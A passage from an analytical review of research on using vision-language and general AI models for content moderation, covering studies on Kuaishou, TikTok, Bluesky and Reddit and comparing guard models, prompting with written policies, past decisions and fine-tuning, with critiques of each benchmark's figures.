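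The main measure was PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as a model's cut-off is lowered to catch more violations. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of videos that are violating. LLaVA, an open general model, scored 23.2 out of 100 without training and 68.7 after training that included about 100,000 moderation examples. The gain is large, but the untrained model was a weak baseline. Its AUROC was 58.6, where guessing gives 50, and the researchers did not test a leading commercial model.

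A later TikTok study shows how hard the task remains when violations are rare. In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an in-house model that processes sound directly instead of relying on a transcript. Their test sets, drawn from three months of traffic in over 100 languages, had about 45,500 videos and live streams for a policy on sexual content and 117,400 for one on violence. Violations made up 12% of the first set and 8% of the second. The fully trained model reached a PR-AUC of 0.554 on sexual content and 0.580 on violence, up from 0.447 and 0.559 for a version that used transcripts. These scores can't be compared directly with KuaiMod's 92.4% accuracy, but they suggest far more room for error. The test also favours clear cases somewhat, because a high-confidence violation label had to lead the next most common label by at least two votes.

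### General models do not always over-flag

Other tests on Chinese video services show that general models both flag harmless content and miss harmful content. A service therefore couldn't correct them simply by making them less strict, as it could if they all tended to over-flag as GPT-4o did on Kuaishou.

In an example from Kuaishou's advertising moderation, *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect violations such as exaggerated income claims in short video advertisements. Without additional training, InternVL3-8B caught 96% of the violating advertisements, but only 46% of its flags were correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another general model of similar size, caught 58% of the same violating advertisements, and 83% of its flags were correct. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B was better balanced, catching 84% with 77% of its flags correct.

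After training on the company's cases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an F1 of 0.97. As with KuaiMod, the choice of compliant examples probably raised the score, because they included popular advertisements with few complaints. The results table has a second pair of recall columns, whose headings appear to be swapped. With the headings corrected, these columns confirm that InternVL over-flagged and Qwen did not, but the trained model's recall there is 0.78, not the 0.96 used to calculate its F1.

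An academic test on Kuaishou and its rival Douyin found that general models mostly missed harmful videos. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined videos that could harm teenagers, from dangerous stunts to sexualised footage of minors. The researchers based their categories on China's rules for protecting minors online and labelled the videos themselves, so the test does not measure agreement with the platforms' moderators. All the prompted models received full definitions of the categories:

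| Model | Harmful videos caught | Acceptable videos flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8% | 1% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17% | 9% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31% | 3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Max, with 128 examples | 76% | 17% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 92% | 3% | 94.3% |

Claude Opus 4.1 and the fine-tuned model wrongly flagged the same share of acceptable videos, but the fine-tuned model caught three times as many harmful ones. Changing Claude's cut-off to catch more harmful videos would also make it wrongly flag more acceptable ones, so a difference in strictness does not explain the whole gap. These models could not reliably identify the videos the researchers would consider harmful from definitions alone. Qwen-VL-Max did much better with 128 examples in its prompt, but it is a different model, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

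A test with equal numbers of harmful and acceptable videos can mislead, as the fine-tuned model's results show. In a balanced test of this kind, 96% of its flags were correct. Zhou and colleagues also used the model to search 168,165 videos recommended to simulated teenage accounts, and it flagged 6.1% of them. If it wrongly flagged 3.4% of the acceptable videos in those feeds, as it did in the test, roughly half of its flags there would be wrong.

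Giving a general model more information and questioning it in stages can also raise accuracy as much as training does. For *Beyond the Explicit*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,110 videos from Douyin, Kuaishou, Instagram and other services. Qwen3-VL-8B, given definitions and decision criteria but no further training, reached 74.3% accuracy. The researchers then added descriptions of the speakers' emotions and background sounds, and asked the model to choose a broad category before checking the video against detailed criteria for it. Accuracy rose to 91.1%, although the researchers trained only a separate audio model, on 300 clips. With the same information but only one round of questioning, accuracy was 84.8%.

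The improvement was smaller where social norms mattered most. One category covers videos promoting values that Chinese regulators and platforms consider harmful, such as treating a partner's pregnancy as a reason to leave. Qwen3-VL originally identified 27 of 172 such videos. The new method raised this to 73 but still missed more than half, even with written criteria.

General models can err in either direction. Li and colleagues blame a "safety bias" that makes these models choose the harmless label too often, but in their own results LLaVA-Video had an F1 of 0.64 on harmful videos and only 0.16 on acceptable ones, which means it flagged almost everything. A service therefore has to measure both how often harmful videos are missed and how often acceptable ones are flagged, using the model and prompt it plans to use.

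### UNIVID: describing videos with the policy in mind

KuaiMod produces a decision with an explanation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built *UNIVID*, a model that mainly writes descriptions for other models to use. They say it runs on their "global-scale short-video platform" and do not name the platform, but TikTok fits that description.

Where an ordinary caption might say that some friends are enjoying a ride through town, a policy-aware caption would say that three men are riding on one motorcycle, because the number of riders may violate a rule on dangerous activities. To teach the model which details matter, the team had GPT-4o draft captions and answer questions about videos. Trained annotators then corrected factual errors, added missing details, and linked each violation to the relevant section of the company's policy. The main training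 stage used 3.2 million captions and 2 million question-and-answer pairs.

Three parts of the moderation system use the results. A filter combines a numerical representation of the caption with other signals to pick out risky videos. A smaller version of UNIVID, trained on a million human-labelled videos, then decides whether to approve each one. It can retrieve the three most similar cases from about 100,000 past violations, which helps it find rare violations but causes some additional false flags. The third part detects new trends, such as a dangerous school prank, from fewer than 50 examples. The decision model's prompt states the video's region, so the model could learn regional differences, but the paper gives no results by region.

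CapBench, the team's internal benchmark, tests captions rather than moderation decisions. It has 17,210 videos, 11,476 of which contain violations. People refined a reference caption for each video, then Gemini 2.5 Pro divided the caption into at most ten short events and marked those that are evidence of a violation. The model being tested writes a caption of up to 150 words, and Gemini judges whether that caption supports each event. Violation recall is the percentage of marked events that the caption supports.

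| Model | Violation recall | Sexual abuse | Integrity (such as misinformation) | Cost per million videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 44.3 | 67.5 | $3,444 |
| UNIVID-7B | 54.3 | 51.3 | 50.1 | $180 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 17.4 | 57.6 | $4,830 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 13.0 | 6.9 | 14.2 | not given |

The best general model therefore matched the company's own but cost about 19 times as much. UNIVID led on sexual abuse, and Gemini led on misinformation and deception. The paper's text says that UNIVID beat GPT-4.1 in every area, but the table shows GPT-4.1 ahead on integrity. The text also calls the OpenAI model GPT-4o in one place, although the tables list GPT-4.1.

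GPT-4.1 refused to describe some sensitive videos (a refusal rate of 12.9%), and each refusal counted as an empty caption. If the refused videos were typical of the violating videos, GPT-4.1 would have scored about 41 on those it did describe, so refusals explain only part of its deficit. The captioning prompt told the models to look for details that might violate the platform's policy but did not include the policy, which UNIVID had learned in training.

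Gemini's score warrants some caution because Gemini also extracted the events and judged the captions. It may have recognised its own way of describing a scene more easily than another model's. Having human judges check a few hundred captions would show how much this affects the score.

The paper's most prominent results are for the whole moderation system. In a simulated evaluation, missed violations, weighted by views, fell from 0.255% to 0.146% (a relative drop of 42.7%), and the "overkill rate", which measures wrongful enforcement, fell from 35.4% to 22.3% (a 37.0% drop). The paper does not define this rate, but it is probably the share of enforcement actions that were wrong, because no service could wrongly remove a third of all acceptable uploads. If so, more than one in five enforcement actions would still be wrong.

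Both figures compare the new system with ByteDance's previous one, which used more than 1,000 separate models for individual policies. They do not show how a system built on Gemini or GPT-4.1 would have performed.

### What the live trials measured

Kuaishou ran A/B tests of KuaiMod, in which some users got the new system and the rest served as a comparison group. Kuaishou applied KuaiMod only to videos that users had already reported more than five times, and stopped promoting those it classified as violating. The rate of user reports fell by 24.3% on NEBULA, a lightweight version of the app, and by 19.0% on Featured, which shows higher-quality videos.

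Because the trial had a comparison group, the fall in reports can reasonably be credited to KuaiMod, but fewer reports do not necessarily mean better moderation. If Kuaishou had simply stopped promoting every video with more than five reports, without using a model, reports would probably have fallen at least as much, and many acceptable but unpopular videos would have disappeared too. The trial results do not include the share of removals that were correct or a comparison with GPT-4o. They also provide little evidence about violations that nobody reports, such as an insult that only members of a small community understand.

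The number of daily users and the total time spent in the app changed by less than 0.02%. This suggests that the removals did not drive viewers away, but viewers rarely notice that a video is missing. The trial did not measure effects on uploaders, who would notice the removals.

TikTok's A/B test of its two-stage system is more informative about wrongful flags because it measured precision. Across 12 types of violation, automatic actions rose by 41% while precision improved by 19%, so the extra actions did not come simply from a stricter threshold. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared the system only with TikTok's earlier one. Their test, too, supports training a vision-language model on platform decisions, but it does not show whether this is better than prompting a stronger general model.

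### How many decisions a service needs

Small services rarely have as many moderation decisions as Kuaishou, and good labels take time to produce even at Meta. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's policy staff first label a few hundred examples. They then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who together produce a few hundred labels a week. Expanding a set of good labels from a few hundred to a few thousand usually takes several months.

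A service may not need tens of thousands of examples to train a model on its own moderation decisions. On three of Meta's moderation tasks, models trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained by supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. In the advertising study at Kuaishou, 5,000 examples tied to specific rules gave the same F1, 0.867, as 13,000 ordinary ones. A platform with a few experienced moderators could therefore adapt a general model to its own threshold at moderate cost.

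Ye and colleagues explain how the filters that clean training data can leave even a large collection with few examples from small communities. A filter that discards unclear recordings, for instance, may remove a far larger share of the material in minority languages than of the rest. Suppose 10% of a platform's videos are in such languages, and the filters keep 20% of these but 80% of the others. Minority languages would then make up only 2.7% of the training data. Giving the surviving examples more weight can help, but not with types of content that the filters removed entirely.

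Their own model recognised speech better than two small general models in 13 of 18 languages, but its error rate in Arabic was 45.5%, about twice that of Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Speech recognition is only one part of moderation, and the study does not compare the models' moderation in Arabic. Still, a platform that replaces a general model with its own could lose accuracy in some languages even if its average accuracy improves.

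## Platform rules in the prompt: general models given the written policy

A service with clear rules but few labelled posts can't train a model as Kuaishou did, but it can put the rules in a general model's prompt. Majumdar and colleagues tested this approach with ModerationBench, their September 2026 dataset of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. General models given the full policy did much better than Bluesky's own system and better than two safety guard models. However, Bluesky's labels mostly cover familiar categories such as pornography, gore and threats. General models have done much worse with the more specific rules of Reddit communities.

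### Four sets of posts

Bluesky makes its posts, and the labels that its moderation service attaches to them, available as public data streams. The team collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025, along with posts from verified organisations, and drew four sets of 1,000:

| Set | How the team chose the posts | Judged harmful | What the set tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Uniform sample of all posts | 2.7% | Finding rare harmful posts in ordinary traffic |
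| Moderated | Posts with a Bluesky label, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% | Recognising what Bluesky already labels |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% | Finding what Bluesky missed |
| Safe | Posts from verified news, science, academic, government and non-profit accounts | 0% | Leaving harmless posts alone |

"Harmful" here means that a post needs one of Bluesky's labels. Bluesky allows consensual adult content if it carries the right label, so an error often means a missing or unnecessary label, not a wrongful removal.

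The moderated set is a weak test of whether a model flags too much, because 84% of its posts are harmful and flagging every post would give an F1 of 0.91. Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 all scored 0.92. On the more demanding near-moderated set, Gemini found 87% of the harmful posts, and 80% of its flags were correct. Bluesky's system scored zero on that set only because the team had chosen posts without a Bluesky label. The 34.6% figure is not an estimate of how much harmful content Bluesky misses overall, since the team searched 40 million posts for the closest matches to labelled ones.

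None of the four models flagged any of the safe posts when given the full policy. That is reassuring, but the safe posts came from government agencies and newspapers, which rarely post anything that resembles a violation.

Two members of the research team labelled every post using Bluesky's published definitions, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but they initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the number finally judged harmful. No Bluesky moderators took part, so a model that beats Bluesky's system on this benchmark has more closely matched the researchers' reading of Bluesky's rules. In Kuaishou's test, by contrast, the company's own moderators had labelled the videos.

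### Three layers of policy

The team varied how many of the policy's three layers the models received. Short definitions explain each label; "rude", for example, covers crude or disrespectful content without a constructive purpose. Bluesky's community guidelines add the reasons for moderation and list protected expression, such as journalism and accounts of recovery from addiction or self-harm. Detailed rules set the boundaries of each label. For example, underwear showing above low-worn trousers counts as "sexual", but crude language expressing exasperation at a situation does not count as "rude".

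Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the team reconstructed the detailed layer. Bluesky applies six of the nine labels automatically with help from Hive, a commercial image classifier. For these, the team had Claude Sonnet turn Hive's documentation into policy points. For rude, intolerant and threatening posts, which human moderators label, the team drew on Bluesky's transparency report. The models may therefore have received rules that differ from those Bluesky's staff apply.

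Models given only the label definitions flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the models' flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. A likely reason is that the definitions mainly describe what to flag, while the detailed rules also contain exceptions. The community guidelines also reduced flagging in most models, but less reliably than the detailed rules. Adding the guidelines to the detailed rules slightly increased flagging again for some models.

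Gemma 4 gave 95% of the random posts the same verdict at every level of policy detail. But the other 5% are about 49 posts, more than the 38 it flagged with the full policy. When harmful posts are this rare, changing a small share of decisions can change the results a lot.

### Results on random posts

The published scores fit a set of 988 random posts, 24 of them harmful. The paper's slightly higher figure of 2.7% may include posts that the team did not use for scoring. With the full policy in the prompt, the results correspond to these counts:

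| System | Harmful posts caught, out of 24 | Acceptable posts flagged, out of 964 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 15 | 19 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

Compared with Bluesky's system, Gemini caught 13 more harmful posts and wrongly flagged 13 others. The smaller differences between models are uncertain because there were so few harmful posts, but Bluesky's system clearly missed most of what the annotators considered harmful.

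Part of the reason is that Bluesky acts on Hive's scores only above high fixed cut-offs, such as 0.96 for self-harm and 0.90 for sexual activity, which let more violations through. Hive also examines only images, so human moderators have to catch rude or threatening text, and they can't read every post. A general model reads text and images together and applies all the labels at once.

Gemini's rate of wrong flags was 13 in 964. Bluesky users published about 114 million posts a month during the collection period, so the same rate would mean about 1.5 million wrong flags a month. With the full policy, Gemini also cost about one US cent per post, which would come to more than a million dollars a month for all of Bluesky. Gemma 4 is cheaper to run at scale because a service can host it itself. On a single high-end processor, it handled about 49 posts with text and an image per minute with the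 full policy, compared with 61 with only the label definitions. At the full-policy speed, about 54 such processors could handle Bluesky's average traffic.

These results give little evidence of how well models recognise harmful content specific to a culture. Majumdar and colleagues give no scores by language, country or community, so a model could do well on average and still miss most insults in a local dialect. They also judged each post on its own. A reply that looks rude might be friendly teasing in its thread, and a harmless caption might link to a harmful page. The benchmark does not cover video or sound.

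### Past decisions as examples

Moderators can also learn a policy from cases, so the team tried replacing the guidelines and detailed rules with Bluesky's past decisions. They kept the label definitions in the prompt and added, for each label, ten posts to which Bluesky had applied it and ten safe posts. They compared choosing the labelled posts at random, choosing the most typical ones for each label, and choosing those most similar to the post under review.

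Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the full written policy. GPT-5.6 also scored about the same, at 0.42, while Gemma 4 fell from 0.52 to 0.47. With the examples, Gemma caught 22 of the 24 harmful posts, up from 16, but wrongly flagged 48 acceptable posts, up from 22.

Choosing the examples most similar to the post being judged worked worst. Across ten models, the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged was 13.6% with typical examples and 28.7% with similar ones. The label "rude" accounted for many of these errors.

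The design of the prompts probably contributed to the false alarms. For every post, the team retrieved the ten most similar posts under each of nine harmful labels, but only ten safe ones. A harmless complaint about a football match would appear among dozens of similar posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful. The open models also had three chances to raise a false alarm, because they answered a separate question about each of three groups of labels, and a harmful label in any answer flagged the post.

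Examples were also much more expensive than written rules, because many of them contain images. Running Gemini on the whole benchmark cost $41 with the full written policy and $113 with typical examples. For GPT-5.6, the cost rose from $63 to $2,001. Gemini's provider also blocked some prompts that contained explicit examples, so the model gave no answer for 11.4% of the moderated posts in one example setting. With written rules, the highest refusal rate was 0.7%.

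Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, had more success with examples similar to the post being judged. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. Neither handles images, so another model described the pictures in words. When Jev saw the five most similar ModerationBench posts with the annotators' labels, its F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.79 and its AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94. These examples could be mostly safe if the closest posts were safe, and the same people had labelled both the examples and the test posts. Majumdar and colleagues, by contrast, used Bluesky's decisions as examples, and their annotators disagreed with about one in six of those in the moderated set.

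However, Mazzoni and Failla's figures combine all four sets, which look different from one another. If a post's closest neighbours all came from scientific organisations, their labels would indicate that the post was probably safe. The gain might be smaller on random posts alone.

### Safety guard models do worse than general ones

The result that most challenges the case for specialised models concerns two safety guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Mistral's Shieldstral. Majumdar and colleagues compared each with a general model from the same family:

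| Model and policy | Harmful random posts caught, out of 24 | Acceptable random posts flagged, out of 964 | F1 on random posts | Safe-set posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own list of harms | 10 | 104 | 0.14 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 12 | 62 | 0.24 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 20 | 46 | 0.44 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 23 | 315 | 0.13 | 7.3% |
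| Mistral Small 3.2, Bluesky's policy | 21 | 75 | 0.35 | 1.6% |

Llama Guard's own list of harms differs from Bluesky's, which partly explains its score of 0.14. Giving it Bluesky's policy closed only a third of the gap between its score and Llama 4's. Even then, it missed more harmful posts and flagged more acceptable ones than Llama 4 did, so strictness alone can't explain the difference. It often passed targeted insults and nudity that the policy in its prompt explicitly covered. Training on a fixed list of harms seems to have made the model less responsive to a different list.

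Shieldstral should have had an advantage because its developers trained it to accept new policies. On the developers' own test of this ability, *Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 91.3%, close to the 94.1% of a much larger guard model from OpenAI. Shieldstral caught 23 of the 24 harmful Bluesky posts but flagged about a third of the acceptable ones.

The number of questions may be one cause of the false alarms. Shieldstral outputs yes or no, so the team asked about each of ten harm labels separately and flagged the post if any score reached 0.5. If each question produced a false alarm on 4% of acceptable posts, and these errors were independent, 34% of acceptable posts would be flagged at least once. A higher cut-off might remove many of these false alarms, but the team used only the default.

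F1 depends heavily on how common harmful posts are, which also helps explain why the two F1 scores seem to conflict. On the moderated set, where most posts are harmful, Shieldstral scored 0.91, the same as Mistral Small. A guard model can do well on a test made up mostly of violations and still be unusable on ordinary posts.

Size may explain part of both gaps. Shieldstral has three billion parameters, while Mistral Small has 24 billion. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion, fewer than Llama 4 Scout. The comparisons show that these guard models are a poor choice for Bluesky but do not isolate the effect of safety training.

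These results are consistent with the success of models trained on a platform's own cases, such as Kuaishou's KuaiMod. KuaiMod was trained on the same kind of decisions it was tested on, whereas Llama Guard was trained on one company's list of AI hazards and then had to apply another company's rules to social media posts. The team did not train a model on any of the 11.9 million Bluesky labels it collected, so ModerationBench does not show whether such a model would beat Gemini.

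### The same rules, read differently

Given identical instructions, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 usually chose the same label on the moderated set, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. To study the cases where they disagreed, the team asked each model to explain its decision and quote the parts of the policy that supported it.

One post reads "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labelled it a threat, citing the policy's ban on promoting violence, while Qwen labelled it acceptable, citing the protection for provocative political opinion. Another post says of the US government "Kill it with fire!" Gemma labelled that one protected political commentary, and Qwen labelled it a threat. Neither model was stricter on both posts, and the policy contains text that supports each decision.

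Gemma and Qwen together quoted only 60% of the policy's 177 rules. When they chose the same label, they tended to quote the same rules, and the rank correlation between how often each model quoted each rule was 0.82. When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. For posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen passed, Gemma tended to quote the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to quote the exceptions to it.

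The quotations do not prove that the models based their decisions on these rules, because the team asked for the quotations only afterwards. A model can find support for almost any verdict in a policy with 88 principles and guidelines and 78 detailed rules.

Two of the researchers reviewed every disagreement between the models and chose the better decision, with the option of accepting both or neither. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27 on the better decision and 0.25 on which model had better support in the policy. Agreement should be lower here than on the whole benchmark, because two capable models had already disagreed on these posts. Still, the low agreement limits what a longer policy can achieve, because it is hard to call a model's choice an error when two people who have studied the rules can't agree on the post.

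How much the annotators disagreed depended on the labels. When Gemma labelled a post "sexual" and Qwen labelled it "porn", the annotators preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of cases. They agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time when Gemma labelled a post "rude" and Qwen allowed it. A platform could settle many disputes over sexual content by clarifying a definition, but it would first have to decide what its policy on rudeness should be before it could settle those over rude posts.

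### Rules that belong to one community

Bluesky's labels apply across the platform, but on Reddit, volunteer moderators write additional rules for each community, or subreddit. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test built from these rules, with 13,371 violations from 1,989 subreddits in nine languages.

The team started from public replies in which moderators told a user which rule a comment had broken. It paired each of these comments with one from the same discussion that had drawn no such reply. Each model is given the subreddit's description and all its rules, and must choose the broken rule or "No rules broken". Always choosing "No rules broken" gives 50% accuracy. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, reached about 58%.

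The baseline is misleading because it makes the model seem to have learned almost nothing. A subreddit has about seven or eight rules, so random guessing would find the right answer for a violating comment roughly one time in eight or nine. GPT-5.2 found it 43% of the time, but it lost most of this advantage because it wrongly flagged 27% of the acceptable comments as breaking a rule, an error the baseline can never make.

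Choosing the wrong rule also counts as a complete failure. In one example from the subreddit for Santa Monica, California, a user suggests that another user works for a businessman involved in a local hotel dispute, and insults the businessman. The moderators had cited a rule against calling people "paid shills", but GPT-5.2 chose the general rule about respecting other users. Its answer would still have satisfied a moderator who only wanted problematic comments flagged.

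The model did comparatively well on civility (69% accuracy), language (66%) and self-promotion (63%). It fell below the 50% baseline on low-effort comments (43%), relevance (44%) and demands for evidence (47%). Far more subreddits have rules on civility and self-promotion than on any other subject, and Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models handle universal norms better than local ones. This is plausible, but across all types of rule, accuracy was only weakly related to how many subreddits had such a rule. Some rules, such as "No low-effort posts", may be hard for an outsider to apply because they are vague, even if they are common.

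PluRule's labels have weaknesses too. The benchmark matches comments from 2023 or earlier to the rules in force in November 2025, and some subreddits may have added or changed rules in between. Some of the "acceptable" comments may be violations that no moderator noticed. The benchmark also leaves out deleted comments, which probably include many of the most serious violations.

On PluRule, adding the discussion, the original post, labels for the participants and any images raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by less than three points, and the images contributed nothing. PluRule therefore mostly tests how well models read rules and comments. The small gain also suggests that adding conversation threads to ModerationBench might change results less than expected, although replies on the two platforms may differ.

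Past decisions from the same community were more useful. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev every rule of a subreddit, then added five similar comments on which its moderators had already ruled, without changing the possible answers:

| System on the PluRule test set | Accuracy | Violations matched to the right rule | Acceptable comments cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No rules broken" | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
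| GPT-5.2, rules and full context | 57.6% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| Jev, rules only | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Jev, rules and past decisions | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Jev, past decisions only | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% |

Adding past decisions to the rules helped Jev on both kinds of comment, so it did not just become stricter or more lenient. The last row shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. Without the written rules, Jev could choose only among rules that appeared in the retrieved cases. Its accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-5.2's because it cleared nearly everything, but it identified far fewer violations.

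In the six subreddits with the most cases, past decisions raised Jev's accuracy by 12 points. The gain on the full test set was smaller, at five points, probably because most of the 1,989 subreddits have no cases to retrieve in PluRule's training data. Jev gained 22 points on sentences labelled under Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies. Laya, the other model, gained nine points on the Facebook policies but hardly anything on PluRule, and in the six large subreddits it lost a point. A moderation team therefore can't assume that past decisions will help every model.

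Another option is to train a specialised model on moderation decisions from many communities. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) did this with small question-answering models, using decisions from Reddit and Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. The models identified broken rules better than earlier systems did, including in communities and under rules absent from their training data, so a specialised model trained on many sets of rules isn't necessarily limited to those rules.

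### The same picture under different policies

In all these tests, a model can score well on many items without reading the policy closely, because it has already learned what most people find offensive. The test by Song and colleagues prevents this by keeping the picture fixed and changing the rules. Their Policy Shift Score gives credit only when the model is right under both the policy that allows the picture and the one that blocks it. A model that ignores the policy and gives the same answer both times scores 0, and tossing a coin would score at most about 25.

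| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| Song and colleagues' 7B model | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changes its answer correctly when the policy changes. Llama Guard 4 does even worse, which is consistent with its poor response to Bluesky's policy. The strongest general models adapt, but their answers before and after the change are both right only about half the time.

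Song and colleagues' model started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so its score of 72.1 comes from training. The most important step paired prompts that showed the same image under two policies, one that blocked it and one that allowed it, and rewarded the model for giving a higher "unsafe" score under the blocking policy. When the team trained on such prompts without this comparison, average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, so the extra data alone was not enough.

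Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that a guard model trained on a single policy can do worse than a general model when the policy changes. They edited harmful images to remove the problem, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the originals and the edited versions under five policies, from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss. QwenGuard-7B, a guard model trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 84.6 on the benchmark that came with its training data, while the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.1. Across the five policies, QwenGuard averaged 32.8 and the general model averaged 48.7.

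The team also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time. After supervised fine-tuning on the policy that allows everything, the model approved every image under all the other policies too, which is unsurprising because it had never seen an image labelled harmful. Piao and colleagues also report severe losses after training on the strictest policy, but the score fell by only about seven points under the most permissive policy and one under the next, and it rose under the other three. Training on one policy can damage a model's ability to follow others, but how much depends on the policy and the training method.

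Training with changing rules seems to help more consistently. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained this way, which followed new policies correctly 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. The developers stress that such a model must also learn not to flag a risky image when the current policy does not forbid it.

Some of the policies in Song and colleagues' test concern culture. One, for the Indian market, blocks beef, offensive gestures and acts such as passing objects with the left hand. Another, for Japanese hot-spring bookings and formal workplaces, blocks tattoos and shoes on tatami mats. A photograph of a hamburger should fail the Indian policy and pass the Japanese one. The researchers wrote these policies themselves, and some are crude. A combined "Halal/Kosher" policy blocks all alcohol, although Jewish dietary law permits kosher wine. The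 rules list visible objects and acts, so a model can apply them without knowing why anyone objects. A general model that correctly blocks the hamburger by following the written rule might still miss an insult that depends on a local nickname.

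## Testing the explanations: missing knowledge, unfamiliar rules or poor reading of the image

The remedy for a model's errors depends on their cause. It might be a glossary, a clearer rulebook, better text recognition or a newer model. Researchers can test for a cause by supplying what may be missing and checking whether the errors disappear. These experiments show that general models lack some of the knowledge needed to decode slang and puns. They also suggest that an unfamiliar standard of harm explains much of the models' low scores on regional memes, although few of the experiments clearly separate this cause from missing knowledge.

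### Four explanations and what each predicts

Take the earlier meme of an empty office chair, which uses the local insult "late ferry". A model might pass it for any of four reasons:

| Explanation | Why the model passes the meme | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | It does not know the nickname | A note explaining the nickname |
| Policy gap | It knows the nickname but considers the insult too mild to flag | The community's rule, or examples of its decisions |
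| Poor reading | It misreads the caption or misses the empty chair | The caption typed out, or a description of the picture |
| Outdated training | The nickname spread after the model's training data ended | A newer model, or the same note |

Outdated training is one kind of knowledge gap, and a note supplying the missing information would fix it like any other. But errors caused by outdated training should cluster on recent references.

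A remedy can also work for a reason other than the one being tested. For example, a note calling "late ferry" a cruel insult gives the model a judgement as well as a fact. Labelled examples and fine-tuning supply both too.

### The Chinese study

The most detailed test on regional memes is *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates*, a 2026 study of harmful Chinese memes. Its dataset has 7,042 memes, of which 3,735 are labelled harmful. Native Mandarin speakers wrote two interpretations of every meme, one treating it as harmless and the other as harmful. A second person checked and edited both.

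The researchers tested six models. They fine-tuned the four open ones but not the two closed ones, Qwen-VL-Max and GLM-4V-Flash. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Set-up | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen-VL-Max | GLM-4V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.9 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 50.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| Untrained, with opposing interpretations | 56.6 | 64.3 | 61.4 | 55.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 |
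| Untrained, with interpretations and background | 61.9 | 70.2 | 67.4 | 59.2 | 75.7 | 70.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 82.6 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 72.3 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned, with interpretations | 94.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 89.7 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned, with interpretations and background | 94.8 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 91.5 | – | – |

The published rates are consistent with a test set of about 1,408 memes, 747 of them harmful, so a model that flagged every meme as harmful would score 53%. None of the untrained open models reached 60%. The closed models did better, but GLM-4V-Flash led the best open model by only about one point, so the closed models' advantage comes mainly from Qwen-VL-Max.

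The untrained models mostly missed harmful memes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B caught 24% of them and wrongly flagged about 3% of the acceptable ones. Either missing knowledge or unfamiliar rules could produce this pattern.

Fine-tuning on labels alone raised accuracy by 21 to 29 points. The models could have learned Chinese slang, the dataset's standard of harm, or both from the roughly 5,600 training memes. The prompt template printed in the paper asks whether a meme expresses harmful content but does not define harm, so a model given that prompt without fine-tuning would have to guess the standard.

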